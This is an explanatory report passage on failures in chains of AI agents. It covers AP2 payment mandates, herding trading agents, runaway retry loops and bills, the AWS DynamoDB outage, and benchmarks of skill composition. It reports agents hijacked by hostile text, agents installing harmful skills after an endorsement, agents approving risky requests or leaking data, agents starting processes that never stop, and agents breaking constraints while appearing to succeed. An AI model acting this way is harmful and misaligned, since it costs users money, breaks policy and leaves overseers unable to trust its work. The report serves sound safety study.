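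Technology and payment companies are developing ways for an agent to prove what its user authorised. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, supported the launch of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. Its working groups are developing shared standards from AP2 and a similar Mastercard framework, according to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026).

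AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. If the user is present for the purchase, they approve the final basket. If they will be away, they first sign "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular purchase within those limits.

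Suppose a user wants an agent to reorder printer paper each month. The user approves the limits on a screen run by ordinary software. The agent fills a basket at a shop, which signs the order details. The agent then sends the payment mandates to whoever holds the user's card details, usually a digital wallet or similar service. The wallet checks them against the user's limits and issues a payment token for that purchase. The shop checks the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order. AP2 requires ordinary code to make all of these checks, even where a company uses a language model for the rest of the job.

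AP2 lets a user limit the amount of each payment, who can be paid, how often the agent may pay and the total budget (*Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*). The budget works like the daily total in the supplier example, but it covers the life of the mandate. A payment is allowed only if it and all earlier payments under the same mandate add up to no more than the budget.

AP2 also makes the realistic assumption that nobody can reliably prevent hostile text from taking over an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent might still buy the wrong paper, but the mandate limits how much it can spend and where.

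These protections are weaker across several transactions because each budget applies to a single mandate, and AP2 defines no limit on total spending across mandates. If a user signs ten mandates for $1,000 each, perhaps months apart and for different tasks, an agent can spend $10,000 without exceeding any of their budgets. AP2 recommends giving users a way to manage their active mandates, which would help users who check them.

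An agent could also try to reuse one open mandate for several purchases before any of them is complete. AP2 forbids this, but it relies on the shopping agent to prevent it, and it also treats that agent as a potential attacker. The specification allows wallets, card networks and payment processors to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to. AP2 suggests that ordinary code inside the shopping agent should check each mandate before signing it. This would work if the developer builds the check correctly, but a shop has no obvious way to confirm that they did.

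The documentation could also lead developers to confuse units. It lists single payments in cents, so 27999 means $279.99, but its example budget is 1000.00, which looks like dollars. A developer who missed the difference could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

AP2 is meant for shopping and would need changes to handle supplier invoices. Even then, it wouldn't necessarily have stopped the forty payments. A mandate identifies a payee by an ID, a name and sometimes a website, but has no field for a bank account. If a fraudster had changed the account behind the right name, the payments would still have matched the mandate and could have gone through unless the payment processor had its own check. AP2 also doesn't currently cover passing mandates from one shopping agent to another, although many limits get lost in handoffs between agents.

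### Agents that act alike

Financial authorities have started to warn about unconnected agents that behave similarly. Suppose 10,000 companies use agents to manage their cash, and all the agents read the same worrying news about a bank. Moving one company's deposits elsewhere may be sensible and within the agent's limits, but if all 10,000 agents do this in the same hour, the bank could fail. This resembles the six reporting agents that overloaded one database, except that no company can see or limit the total withdrawals.

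The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, has warned that treasury agents trained on similar models and pursuing similar goals could create "herd behavior", according to PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech in June, that trading agents that respond in the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. She suggested exploring market-wide safeguards, similar to circuit breakers, that could limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse.

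It isn't yet clear how strongly agents would herd. In some laboratory-style experiments, language models relied more on their own information than people did and followed the crowd less, but they did herd when researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit. Such experiments can't show how thousands of agents would behave in a real market. To study this, the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank are building a simulated market in *Project Logos* (2026), which was still under way in June 2026. The plan includes comparing language-model agents with simpler rule-based ones and looking for the causes of similar behaviour.

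The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, proposed controls for individual firms the same month. According to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), its non-binding guidelines include human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds. A threshold applied to each transaction separately would catch one payment of $192,000 but miss the same amount split into forty payments of $4,800. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to have a person approve every action, and lists consent for multiple transactions among the biggest issues that regulators and standards bodies still have to settle.

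None of these authorities, protocol documents or news reports describes a large public loss from a chain of AI agents making payments or trades. This may be partly because agents still have little direct control over money. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and that people still made most purchases themselves after an agent had recommended something. TechCentral cites a survey in which 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents reported adopting agents, but more than half of those were only running pilots. Some losses may also stay private, because a company that pays a fraudster has little reason to announce it and may record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud without checking which steps agents carried out.

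## Loops, retries and automated repairs

Agents can also run up large bills just by repeating themselves, which can happen in any chain whose output can start it again. For example, a support agent might update a ticket, which causes a workflow to notify the support mailbox, and the notification starts the agent again. Whether the loop dies out or grows depends mostly on the average number of new runs each run triggers.

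### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further runs that one run triggers. Epidemiologists use the same idea for the number of people one patient infects. If half of the support agent's runs lead to one more run, R is 0.5. One starting run then leads on average to 0.5 runs in the next generation, 0.25 in the one after, and so on. The expected total, T, includes the starting run:

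T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Multiplying both sides by R gives RT = R + R² + R³ + …, which is the same series without the 1. Subtracting this from the original series leaves T − RT = 1, so T = 1/(1 − R). This works only when R is below 1, because otherwise the terms don't shrink and the sum has no limit.

| R | Expected total runs | Expected runs in generation 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | Almost none |
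| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 1 | No limit | 1 |
| 1.1 | No limit | 117 |

If an agent answers every automatic acknowledgement, each run triggers exactly one more (R = 1), and the exchange continues indefinitely without growing. With an R of 1.1, the chain has made about 1,280 runs in total by generation 50, and generation 100 alone would have nearly 14,000.

Small changes matter most when R is already close to 1. Suppose a chain with an R of 0.9 averages ten runs, and an administrator adds a workflow that starts only one extra run for every five. R rises to 1.1, and the expected number of runs no longer has a limit.

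The formula assumes that R stays the same as the chain grows and the system gets busier. In practice, a growing chain eventually hits a quota, runs out of money or crashes something. R may also rise with load, because overloaded services fail and failures cause retries.

Individual chains can also be less predictable than an average suggests. Suppose each run independently has a 55 per cent chance of triggering two more runs and a 45 per cent chance of triggering none, so R is 1.1. The probability q that the chain eventually stops satisfies q = 0.45 + 0.55q², because either the first run triggers nothing or both of the chains it starts must stop. q is the smaller solution, about 0.82. A team that tested this chain five times would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing it stop every time.

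A cap on depth stops the chain after a set number of generations. If each run triggers an average of 1.1 others (R = 1.1), a cap of ten generations after the start gives an expected total of about 18 or 19 runs. If every run triggers five others, the same cap allows more than 12 million. A cap on total runs prevents this growth, but only if every run in the chain shares one counter. The count resets if a workflow restarts the agent as a new job with its own counter. Neither cap stops new chains from starting, so with a cap of 100 runs per ticket, 1,000 tickets could still cause 100,000 runs.

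### How retries multiply

The same formula describes a program that repeats a failed call until it succeeds. If each call independently fails with probability p, then R equals p, and the program makes 1/(1 − p) calls on average, or two if calls fail half the time. If the call contains an invalid account number, it fails every time, so R is 1 and the program never stops.

Engineers usually cap the number of attempts, but the caps multiply when several layers of software retry the same work. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its book on running large services, describes three layers above a database. The browser code, the frontend server and the backend server each make up to four attempts, so one click can lead to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database requests.

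This multiplication is easy to miss in normal operation. If database requests fail at random half the time, the three layers send only about two requests per click, because the lowest layer usually succeeds before the others need to retry. They send all 64 only when every request fails, which often means the database is already overloaded.

Google also shows how retries can turn a small overload into a large one. Suppose a backend can accept 10,000 requests per second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100. Clients retry these a second later, along with 10,100 new requests, so the backend receives 10,200. It now rejects 200, and the total rises to 10,300 the next second. If the backend crashes, its traffic moves to other servers and may overload them too.

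An outage may continue even after traffic returns to its original level. In another of Google's examples, a service that worked at 10,000 requests per second starts crashing at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy, traffic may have to fall to about 1,000 requests per second before the rest can recover. Google recommends avoiding retries at more than one layer and setting a shared limit on retries, such as 60 a minute for a whole server process.

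### Retries that nobody configured

Agents can add another layer of retries that no engineer wrote a rule for and that doesn't appear in the configuration. Arize's *What Are Cascading Failures?*, a guide from a company that sells agent monitoring tools, explains that retrying is often implicit in the agent's loop. When a tool fails, the agent chooses its next action based on its goal, and trying the tool again is an obvious choice.

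In Arize's example, the agent calls a tool three times and the software around the tool makes three attempts per call, so one stuck request becomes nine. tianpan.co's *The Cascade Problem*, a personal blog post, adds retries in the agent's software development kit, which brings the total to 27. An orchestrator that gave the failed task to a new sub-agent could multiply the number again.

Agents may also retry after errors that retrying can't fix. Ordinary software can use error codes to distinguish a temporary timeout from a refused permission, but many systems pass errors to the agent as text. If a summary reduces both errors to "the payment failed", the agent has no good way to tell whether another attempt would help. If it changes the request slightly each time, the receiving service may not recognise the repeats and could process the same payment more than once.

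Agents that share a quota can trigger one another's retries. Arize describes an agent that reaches a rate limit and immediately retries, using up the quota for every other session. Those sessions start to fail, and their agents retry too. The agents exchange no messages, as with the six reporting agents that shared a database.

### Agents that kept going

Some published agent projects contain code that can repeat endlessly. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program that searches source code for loops in which an agent can keep making costly calls or accumulating data without an effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 public Python projects and, by reading the code, confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them. The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a retry without a limit.

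In one project, a planner keeps asking a language model for a plan until it gets one it can read and accept. It discards reading errors and retries without limit. When the model returns an empty answer, an assistant published by NVIDIA adds a message asking for a real one and calls the model again. The conversation grows with every attempt, so each call costs more than the last.

Many agent frameworks offer limits on repetition, but these may cover the wrong loop. Suppose an agent may take at most ten turns, and a second agent reviews its answer and sends poor answers back. If each new attempt resets the count, a reviewer that rejects every answer can keep the first agent running forever. Hou and colleagues therefore check whether a limit covers the whole repeated path, not just whether one exists nearby.

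Only 0.7 per cent of the projects contained a confirmed loop, but this is probably an undercount. The program detects only loops visible in the code, so it would miss an agent that stays within its limits while making no progress, or a loop that passes through another company's workflow. Hou and colleagues identified what the code allowed, but did not measure how often the loops happened in practice or what they cost.

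The largest reported bill comes from a case study by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour, with no attacker involved. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that met a corrupted empty value while reconciling a financial company's ledger. A formatting tool failed on the value, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem. The agent may have treated a permanent error as temporary. But the account is second-hand, from a technology company's blog, and the company that paid the bill is unnamed, so outsiders can't check the cause or the cost.

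In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news outlet Semafor, describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex to revive an ambitious project. Codex reviewed the same data repeatedly on a computer he wasn't checking. He returned from a two-week trip to find that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times, for a total of just under $500.

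Automatic top-ups made this loop much more expensive. Whenever Albergotti's credit ran low, his account bought another $5, and he had never set a limit on these purchases. Without them, the loop would have stopped when the credit ran out. The charges are well attested, since he was describing his own bill, but the cause is less certain. Codex's explanation that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally" is no better evidence than the agent's "confession" in the PocketOS case.

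Agents can also leave processes running after they have finished. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system, found the agents susceptible to conversational loops that consumed resources. They also readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. A limit on an agent's turns might not count the work of such a process.

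Longer loops can cost disproportionately more because the model rereads the growing conversation on each turn. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an OWASP example in which the cost of a turn rises from about $0.001 to $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost rose steadily, the first 100 turns would cost about $25 in total, and someone checking only the price of individual turns might miss the problem.

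The same article reports a simulation by the security company Forcepoint. A poisoned source kept suggesting new topics to a research agent, which made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10. With run limits and a circuit breaker, the agent made one call and spent $0.02. Forcepoint chose both the price per call and the 500-call ceiling, so the difference isn't an estimate of what a company would save. Forcepoint had not seen a real case of this particular attack.

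### Repairs that work against each other

Two agents can also keep a chain going by undoing each other's work. Suppose a performance agent doubles the number of servers whenever they are more than 70 per cent busy, and a cost agent halves the number whenever they are less than 40 per cent busy. If ten servers are 75 per cent busy, the performance agent adds ten. The same work spread over 20 servers leaves them 37.5 per cent busy, so the cost agent removes ten. The remaining servers are 75 per cent busy again, and the cycle repeats for as long as demand stays the same.

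Neither threshold is unreasonable, and each agent would pass a test on its own, but the two thresholds are too close together. Doubling the servers halves the load on each, so the cost agent's threshold must be no more than half of the performance agent's. Setting it at 35 per cent would end this cycle, but a team responsible for only one agent might not know the other's threshold.

Joe Vaccaro, a vice president at Cisco, describes a more destructive conflict in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026). In his hypothetical scenario, a database slows down at 2:17 a.m. and a performance agent doubles its capacity. A cost agent detects apparent waste and starts consolidating the database onto fewer instances, while a routing agent sends traffic through it. Two minutes later the database is down, although no agent's log contains an error.

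Vaccaro doesn't explain why the routing agent chooses the database, but the extra capacity could have made it look like a good destination. The cost agent would then remove capacity just as more traffic arrived. He points out that an agent that sees a change may not be able to tell whether another agent made it deliberately or by mistake. An agent that always restores its preferred setting will undo deliberate changes as well as mistakes.

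The scenario is plausible, but there is little public evidence that AI repair agents have caused an outage this way. Vaccaro uses real 2025 outages at AWS, Microsoft's Azure and the internet services company Cloudflare to show how interactions between ordinary automated systems can cause failures. At Cloudflare, one system produced a valid but oversized file, and another correctly rejected it for exceeding its size limit. Vaccaro runs a Cisco business that includes assurance, so he has a commercial reason to stress the need to monitor such interactions.

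### The AWS outage of October 2025

The AWS outage has the best public record because AWS published a detailed account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to it, software looks up the database's address in the domain name system (DNS), a directory that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines.

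AWS used two kinds of automation to keep these addresses current. A Planner regularly produced a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three independent Enactors applied the plans, so that a failure of one wouldn't stop the updates. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use. After finishing, it deleted plans that were much older than the one it had just applied.

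On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow because it had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans and another Enactor applied one.

| Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor |
| --- | --- |
| Checks that its plan is newer than the one in use | |
| Retries several updates | Applies a much newer plan |
| Writes its old plan over the newer one | Starts deleting old plans |
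| | Deletes the old plan, which is now in use |

DynamoDB's main address in the Northern Virginia region then pointed to no servers. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

The delayed Enactor's check was correct when made but out of date by the time of the write. An approval can go out of date in the same way if the facts behind it change before it is used. The clean-up correctly identified an old plan, but its designers had apparently assumed that a plan so old could not be in use. Checking the plan's age as part of each write would have kept the newer plan in place, and blocking the deletion of any plan in use would have prevented the address from becoming empty.

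Vaccaro says the two systems each worked correctly, while AWS calls the cause a latent defect in its DNS automation. Both descriptions are reasonable, since each Enactor followed its procedure but the procedures were unsafe when they overlapped in this order. Testing one Enactor alone would not have exposed the defect.

DynamoDB was unavailable for less than three hours, but the wider disruption lasted more than 14. Part of the delay came from automated recovery. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, can start new ones on a physical machine only if its management system holds a current lease, or registration, for that machine. Many leases expired during the database failure. When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew them, but there were so many that attempts timed out. It then queued more attempts, and recovery stopped making progress.

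In this state, R depended on the length of the queue. A renewal was likely to time out and cause another attempt when many machines were waiting, but with few waiting, most renewals would have succeeded and triggered nothing further. Engineers had no established recovery procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they restricted incoming work and began restarting selected parts of the management system, which cleared its queues. By 5:28 the system had renewed all the leases.

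Automated health checks caused another problem later that morning. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, began using new servers before their network settings had fully arrived. Some health checks alternated between failing and passing, even though the servers were healthy. The automation removed capacity after each failure and restored it after each success. This extra work slowed the checking system, which triggered automatic failover and removed still more capacity. At 9:36 engineers turned the failover off, and the healthy capacity returned to service.

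AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during such a failover. It also planned to test the EC2 recovery process at scale and restrict incoming work based on queue length. It turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the defect.

AWS mentions no AI agent in its account, and the outage is not evidence of how often agents cause such failures. But agents also read information, decide what to do and write a change at different times. Suppose an agent reads a customer's delivery address, spends three minutes using other tools and then saves the whole customer record. If the customer changed the address in the meantime, the agent may restore the old one. The harmful overlap at AWS required an unusual delay, but a gap of several minutes between reading and writing can be normal for an agent.

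An agent might reread the record before saving it, while a fixed script would do this only if programmed to. It is more dependable to include the record's version number in the save request, as tianpan.co recommends. The database then rejects the change if the record has a newer version, whether the request came from an agent, a workflow or a person.

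## Experiments on how often safe parts make an unsafe chain

Spera's three-capability example proves that two safe components can be unsafe together, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Several research groups tried to measure that in 2025 and 2026. Most studied skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs to extend what an agent can do. Public registries offer thousands of skills by different authors, and security scanners usually inspect them one at a time.

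### Skills run alone and together

In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) built SCR-Bench, a benchmark for "skill composition risk". Their agents work in a mock environment of files, services, logs and schedules. A trial counts as harmful only if the agent changes something there, for example by installing a harmful skill or approving a risky request, and not if it only describes a dangerous action.

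The benchmark covers three ways in which one skill can make another dangerous:

- Capability flow: one skill finds a target and another acts on it. For instance, one skill might list the accounts on a system and another might change an account's access rights. The listing skill can't change anything, and the access skill needs someone to name an account.
- Trust transfer: a favourable review from one skill makes a later dangerous action look legitimate. An agent might install a harmful skill because a security-review skill has just endorsed it.
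- Authorization confusion: the agent treats advice or a finding as permission. "This request appears documented" is only a description, but an agent that has to approve or reject the request may take it as a yes.

For capability flow, Xie and colleagues wrote 150 cases about access rights, reporting, device control, network settings and scheduled jobs. They ran each case five times per condition on nine models.

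| Condition | Average share of trials that ended in harm |
| --- | --- |
| Control | 0% |
| Discovery skill only | 0% |
| Action skill only | 1.4% |
| Both skills, neutral wording | 33.6% |
| Both skills, with an instruction to combine them | 35.9% |

The neutral wording described a legitimate task and didn't tell the agent to form a harmful chain. The explicit wording told the agent to use one skill to find a target and the other to act on it. The two rates are so close that most of the agents willing to form the chain apparently did so without being told.

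The averages hide very large differences between models. Dashes mark combinations that Xie and colleagues didn't report.

| Model | Capability flow, both skills, neutral wording | Trust transfer, after an endorsement | Risky approvals, unrelated context | Risky approvals, related context | Risky approvals, strong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 13.1% |
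| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% | – | 10.5% | 8.9% | 17.4% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% | – | 20.1% | 40.0% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% | 30.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | – | 2.9% | 10.2% | 17.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% | – | 26.9% | 40.6% | 43.1% |
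| Kimi-K2 | – | – | 47.3% | 81.9% | 88.4% |
| Average | 33.6% | 83.9% | 15.7% | 27.0% | 34.0% |

Three models had capability-flow rates below 5 per cent, and two had rates above 75 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed a capability-flow chain under neutral wording. Even when instructed to combine the two skills, it caused harm only 0.7 per cent of the time, so its low rate can't be explained just by a failure to notice that the skills fitted together. Resistance to one mechanism is also a poor predictor of resistance to another. The same model installed the harmful skill in all 401 trials that included an endorsement.

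### What the trust and approval figures measure

In Xie and colleagues' trust-transfer experiment, four of five models installed the harmful skill in 96.5 to 100 per cent of trials when it was endorsed, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 25.2 per cent. The mean for all five was 83.89 per cent. Without an endorsement, the mean was 1.1 per cent, and four models never installed the skill. The abstract reports a rate above 96.5 per cent on four of five models, while the introduction reports a rate above 83.89 per cent "on most model backends", although that figure is the mean for all five.

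This comparison is the fairest of the three, because the agent could have installed the harmful skill in both conditions and only the endorsement changed. It is less clearly an example of safe parts making an unsafe whole, because a security review that endorses a harmful skill is itself wrong. The result therefore fits OWASP's category of cascading failures better than the narrower idea of a second-order failure.

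The approval figures have a different problem, because neither involves one skill passing something to another. Risky approvals rose from 15.7 to 27.0 per cent, a relative increase of about 72 per cent. The agent saw unrelated context in the first condition and an ordinary description of a related task in the second. It may have approved more risky requests simply because it knew more about them.

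Only the stronger levels included an upstream skill. A skill that gave strong advice, but not formal permission, raised the average approval rate for risky requests to 34.0 per cent. Xie and colleagues also tested a skill that reported plain findings, but only 52 of the 118 cases met their stricter standard for that condition. On those 52 cases, the models approved 14.6 per cent of risky requests with unrelated context, 35.1 per cent with a related task description, 18.4 per cent with plain findings and 39.6 per cent with strong advice.

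A skill that kept to plain findings led to about half as many risky approvals as an ordinary task description. This suggests that the strength of the wording matters more than whether another skill is present. An easy precaution may be to have review skills report their findings without giving an opinion on whether the request is acceptable.

### How many real skills could combine

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,520 existing skills from ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent, using a framework called SkillReact. A program searched each skill's description and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, using credentials and sending data over the network. The study also defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. For example, a skill that can both read files and send data out could leak files.

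Checked individually, 869 skills had a forbidden combination. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs (651 × 650 ÷ 2). In 47,075 of those pairs, or 22.25 per cent, the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

The program was designed to flag readily. It searched descriptions as well as code for capabilities, so even a phrase such as "no API keys needed" could count as evidence that a skill used credentials. To find out how many flags were justified, Wang and colleagues had two language models judge a sample of 200. A person then checked all 200 and judged 39 to be justified. After weighting the ten combinations by how common they were, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2 per cent of flags were justified, with a 95 per cent interval of 11.3 to 27.4.

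The 22.25 per cent figure is a share of pairs, while the 18.2 per cent figure comes from an audit that sampled hits, so the second is not a corrected version of the first. A hit is one pair matching one forbidden combination. For example, if one skill can read files and use credentials, and its partner can send data out, the pair produces three hits: one for leaking files, one for stealing credentials and one for having all three capabilities together. The 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits.

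| Figure | What it is a share of |
| --- | --- |
| 22.25% | All pairs of passing skills: the program flagged this share |
| 18.2% | All flagged hits: an estimated share that a person would judge real |
| 4.05% | All pairs of passing skills: an estimated share that is really risky |

The last figure is 22.25 per cent multiplied by 18.2 per cent. It assumes that a pair's hits are either all real or all false, which nobody has checked. Even without that assumption, at most 6.8 per cent of pairs are risky, unless the estimate of 14,356 real hits is too low. The share would be 6.8 per cent if every real hit belonged to a different pair, and it could be below 4 per cent if the real hits cluster in a few pairs.

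At a rate of 4 per cent, ten skills chosen at random from the 651 would include an average of about 1.8 risky pairs out of 45. People don't choose skills at random, so the figure could be higher or lower for the sets they actually install.

All the estimates based on the audit depend on one human auditor, who saw both models' verdicts before judging the hits. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 hits, and the auditor upheld all 159. The models may have been right every time, but their verdicts may also have influenced the auditor. Wang and colleagues say the audit needs a second auditor and a blind check.

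A pair counted as "real" if both skills had the capabilities in question and the harm was plausible in some workflow, but no agent had to carry it out. The program flagged more than half of the skills in the sample as having a forbidden combination on their own, and people install such skills anyway. A risky pair may therefore be no more dangerous than many single skills. But a user who avoided those skills could still end up with the same capabilities by installing two others.

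### When the skills made no difference

Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would use such a combination. They installed a pair of skills that together could download a program, save it and run it, and asked the model directly to download a program and run it. They recorded the commands that Anthropic's models issued in nine trials per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the whole sequence every time. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine.

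They also ran a control on six models from other companies, keeping the request the same and changing only the installed skills. Each model answered three times per condition.

| Installed skills | Answers that complied |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| Its partner | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills, but it should have been highest with the risky pair if the combination of skills had caused the harm. In this test, the outcome depended on whether the model tended to obey explicit requests. The drop from 17 to 11 is less informative, because two models switching from agreement to refusal would be enough to produce it.

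Differences in experimental design explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and the capability-flow result, where there was almost no harm until the agent had both skills.

In SCR-Bench, an agent with only the discovery skill can't do the harm, because that skill only reads. Xie and colleagues count a trial as harmful only if the action hits a target that the discovery skill found, so a trial with only the action skill can't count as harmful either. The low rates for single skills therefore result partly from the benchmark's design.

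The control by Wang and colleagues is biased in the opposite direction. The request named the harmful action outright. The six models had no tools and only wrote answers, so no skill could give them the means to do something they otherwise couldn't. Without any skills, 17 of 18 answers already complied, so a risky pair could hardly increase the rate.

A formula from Xie and colleagues helps separate the two effects. It gives the risk of a path through several skills as r = a × q, where a is the probability that the agent takes the path and q is the probability that harm follows if it does. Removing one of two necessary skills brings q close to zero, so r is also close to zero, however likely the agent is to take the path. In the control, the models needed nothing from the skills, so the result depended almost entirely on a.

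The single-skill runs in SCR-Bench are arguably realistic. A reviewer approves a read-only skill because it can't do harm alone, and will be wrong about the safety of the installed set. This is a good argument for reviewing skills together, but it isn't evidence that combining them made the agent less careful.

A fairer test would give the agent only the action skill and have the user name the target. If the agent acted as often as it did with both skills, the discovery skill would have only supplied information. If it acted less often, then receiving the target from another skill would have made the agent less cautious.

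Even without the comparison, the capability-flow trials show that many agents will connect two skills when the wording is neutral. They can't show how common such pairs are, since Xie and colleagues wrote the cases. Wang and colleagues' registry count estimates how often such skills occur together, but not how often an ordinary request leads an agent to combine them.

### Pairs that cause harm during a harmless task

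A later experiment comes closer to measuring that. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of unmodified public skills in a sandbox and checked for eight kinds of harm, such as leaking credentials or destroying files. They drew the pairs from a collection of 4,000 skills. About 98 per cent of the skills they selected passed each of three security scanners.

When the prompt contained only a harmless task, the harm occurred in 17.0 per cent of pairs picked for their complementary capabilities, 7.1 per cent of pairs picked because their subject matter was relevant to the harm, and 3.1 per cent of random pairs. Each method supplied 560 pairs, 70 for each kind of harm.

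The 17.0 per cent figure is relevant when an attacker can choose which skills a victim installs. The 3.1 per cent figure is closer to the rate of accidental harm, although it may be too low because each pair was tested for only one kind of harm. It is close to Wang and colleagues' estimate that 4.05 per cent of pairs are risky, but neither figure confirms the other, because the 3.1 per cent measures harm that happened in a sandbox and Wang and colleagues' estimate measures harm that seemed plausible to an auditor.

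The rate of harm again varied by model. With a more leading prompt that helped connect the two skills, the complementary pairs caused harm in 27.9 per cent of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7 per cent with GPT-4o-mini.

Deliberate attacks succeed far more often. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 91.2 per cent across eight agents, for attacks using 483 chains of tool calls that looked harmless individually.

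### The same action after different histories

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the final action the same and changes what happened before it, instead of comparing one skill with two. In one example, an agent fills in and submits a review form for a marketing partner. The form contains only totals for groups of customers in the harmless version, but in the harmful version it links identifiable customers to their purchases, which company policy forbids. Both versions end with the same command to submit the form.

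They wrote 100 such pairs and asked a language model to find the violations. Given only the final action, the model flagged 9 per cent of the harmful cases. When it could work out the state of the whole workflow, it flagged 96 per cent and correctly passed 94 per cent of the harmless versions. Four other models gave similar results, flagging 7 to 13 per cent of the harmful cases with the action alone and 88 to 97 per cent with the workflow.

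The 9 per cent also follows from the design of the cases. A checker that sees only the action can't tell the two versions apart, so it should flag about as many harmless cases as harmful ones. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty comes partly from this design. The 96 per cent is more informative, because it shows that the missing information was usually enough to find the violation.

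A rule-based guardrail missed 92 per cent of these violations even though it could read the earlier steps. Catching them required inferring facts from the steps, such as whether an approval was still missing or who would receive a message. GuardAgent, a stronger guardrail that reasons about the agent's steps, missed 39 per cent.

### Accidents in ordinary business work

Most of these experiments involve an attacker, an explicitly harmful request or a scenario designed to go wrong. Researchers have studied accidental cascades in real business workflows much less. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks test either the work agents do in business systems or the harm they cause. It tests both in a simulated company with ten systems, including Salesforce, Slack and a human-resources platform.

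Tests of ordinary work can easily miss accidents. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), the automatic checks confirm that the requested record exists, but not that everything else is unchanged, so an agent that also created a duplicate would pass. The researchers therefore searched more than 5,800 runs afterward for unrequested changes. But each task used a single platform, each unwanted change affected one record, and the test had no business rules that could turn such a change into a cascade.

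World of Workflows, the ServiceNow test environment with hidden workflows, has tasks with stated constraints and no attacker. A recount of the results from Gupta and colleagues shows how often apparent success concealed a violation. When the four models saw only their tools' replies, they reached the goal in 59 of 200 attempts, but broke a constraint in 49 of those 59 (83 per cent). When they could see the audit log, they reached the goal 84 times and broke a constraint in 47 of those (56 per cent).

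These figures come closest to a measured rate of accidental cascades, although the researchers designed the tasks around workflow effects. Some violations may also have been agent mistakes unrelated to the workflows. Running the same tasks with the hidden workflows switched off would show how many violations the workflows caused.

Gupta and colleagues also asked models to predict which database fields an action would change. The models were less than 30 per cent accurate and tended to leave out side effects. An agent that can't predict a side effect has little chance of avoiding it, even if it tries to follow the rules.

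Cong and colleagues audited four weeks of work by an AI marketing assistant at a real, unnamed online retailer. The agent wrote promotional text, read customer data and prepared email campaigns. It did well by the usual measures, completing 92 per cent of its tasks, with 8 per cent of outcomes breaking a policy. But when Cong and colleagues judged the final actions against everything earlier in the workflow, they put the remaining risk at 61 per cent.

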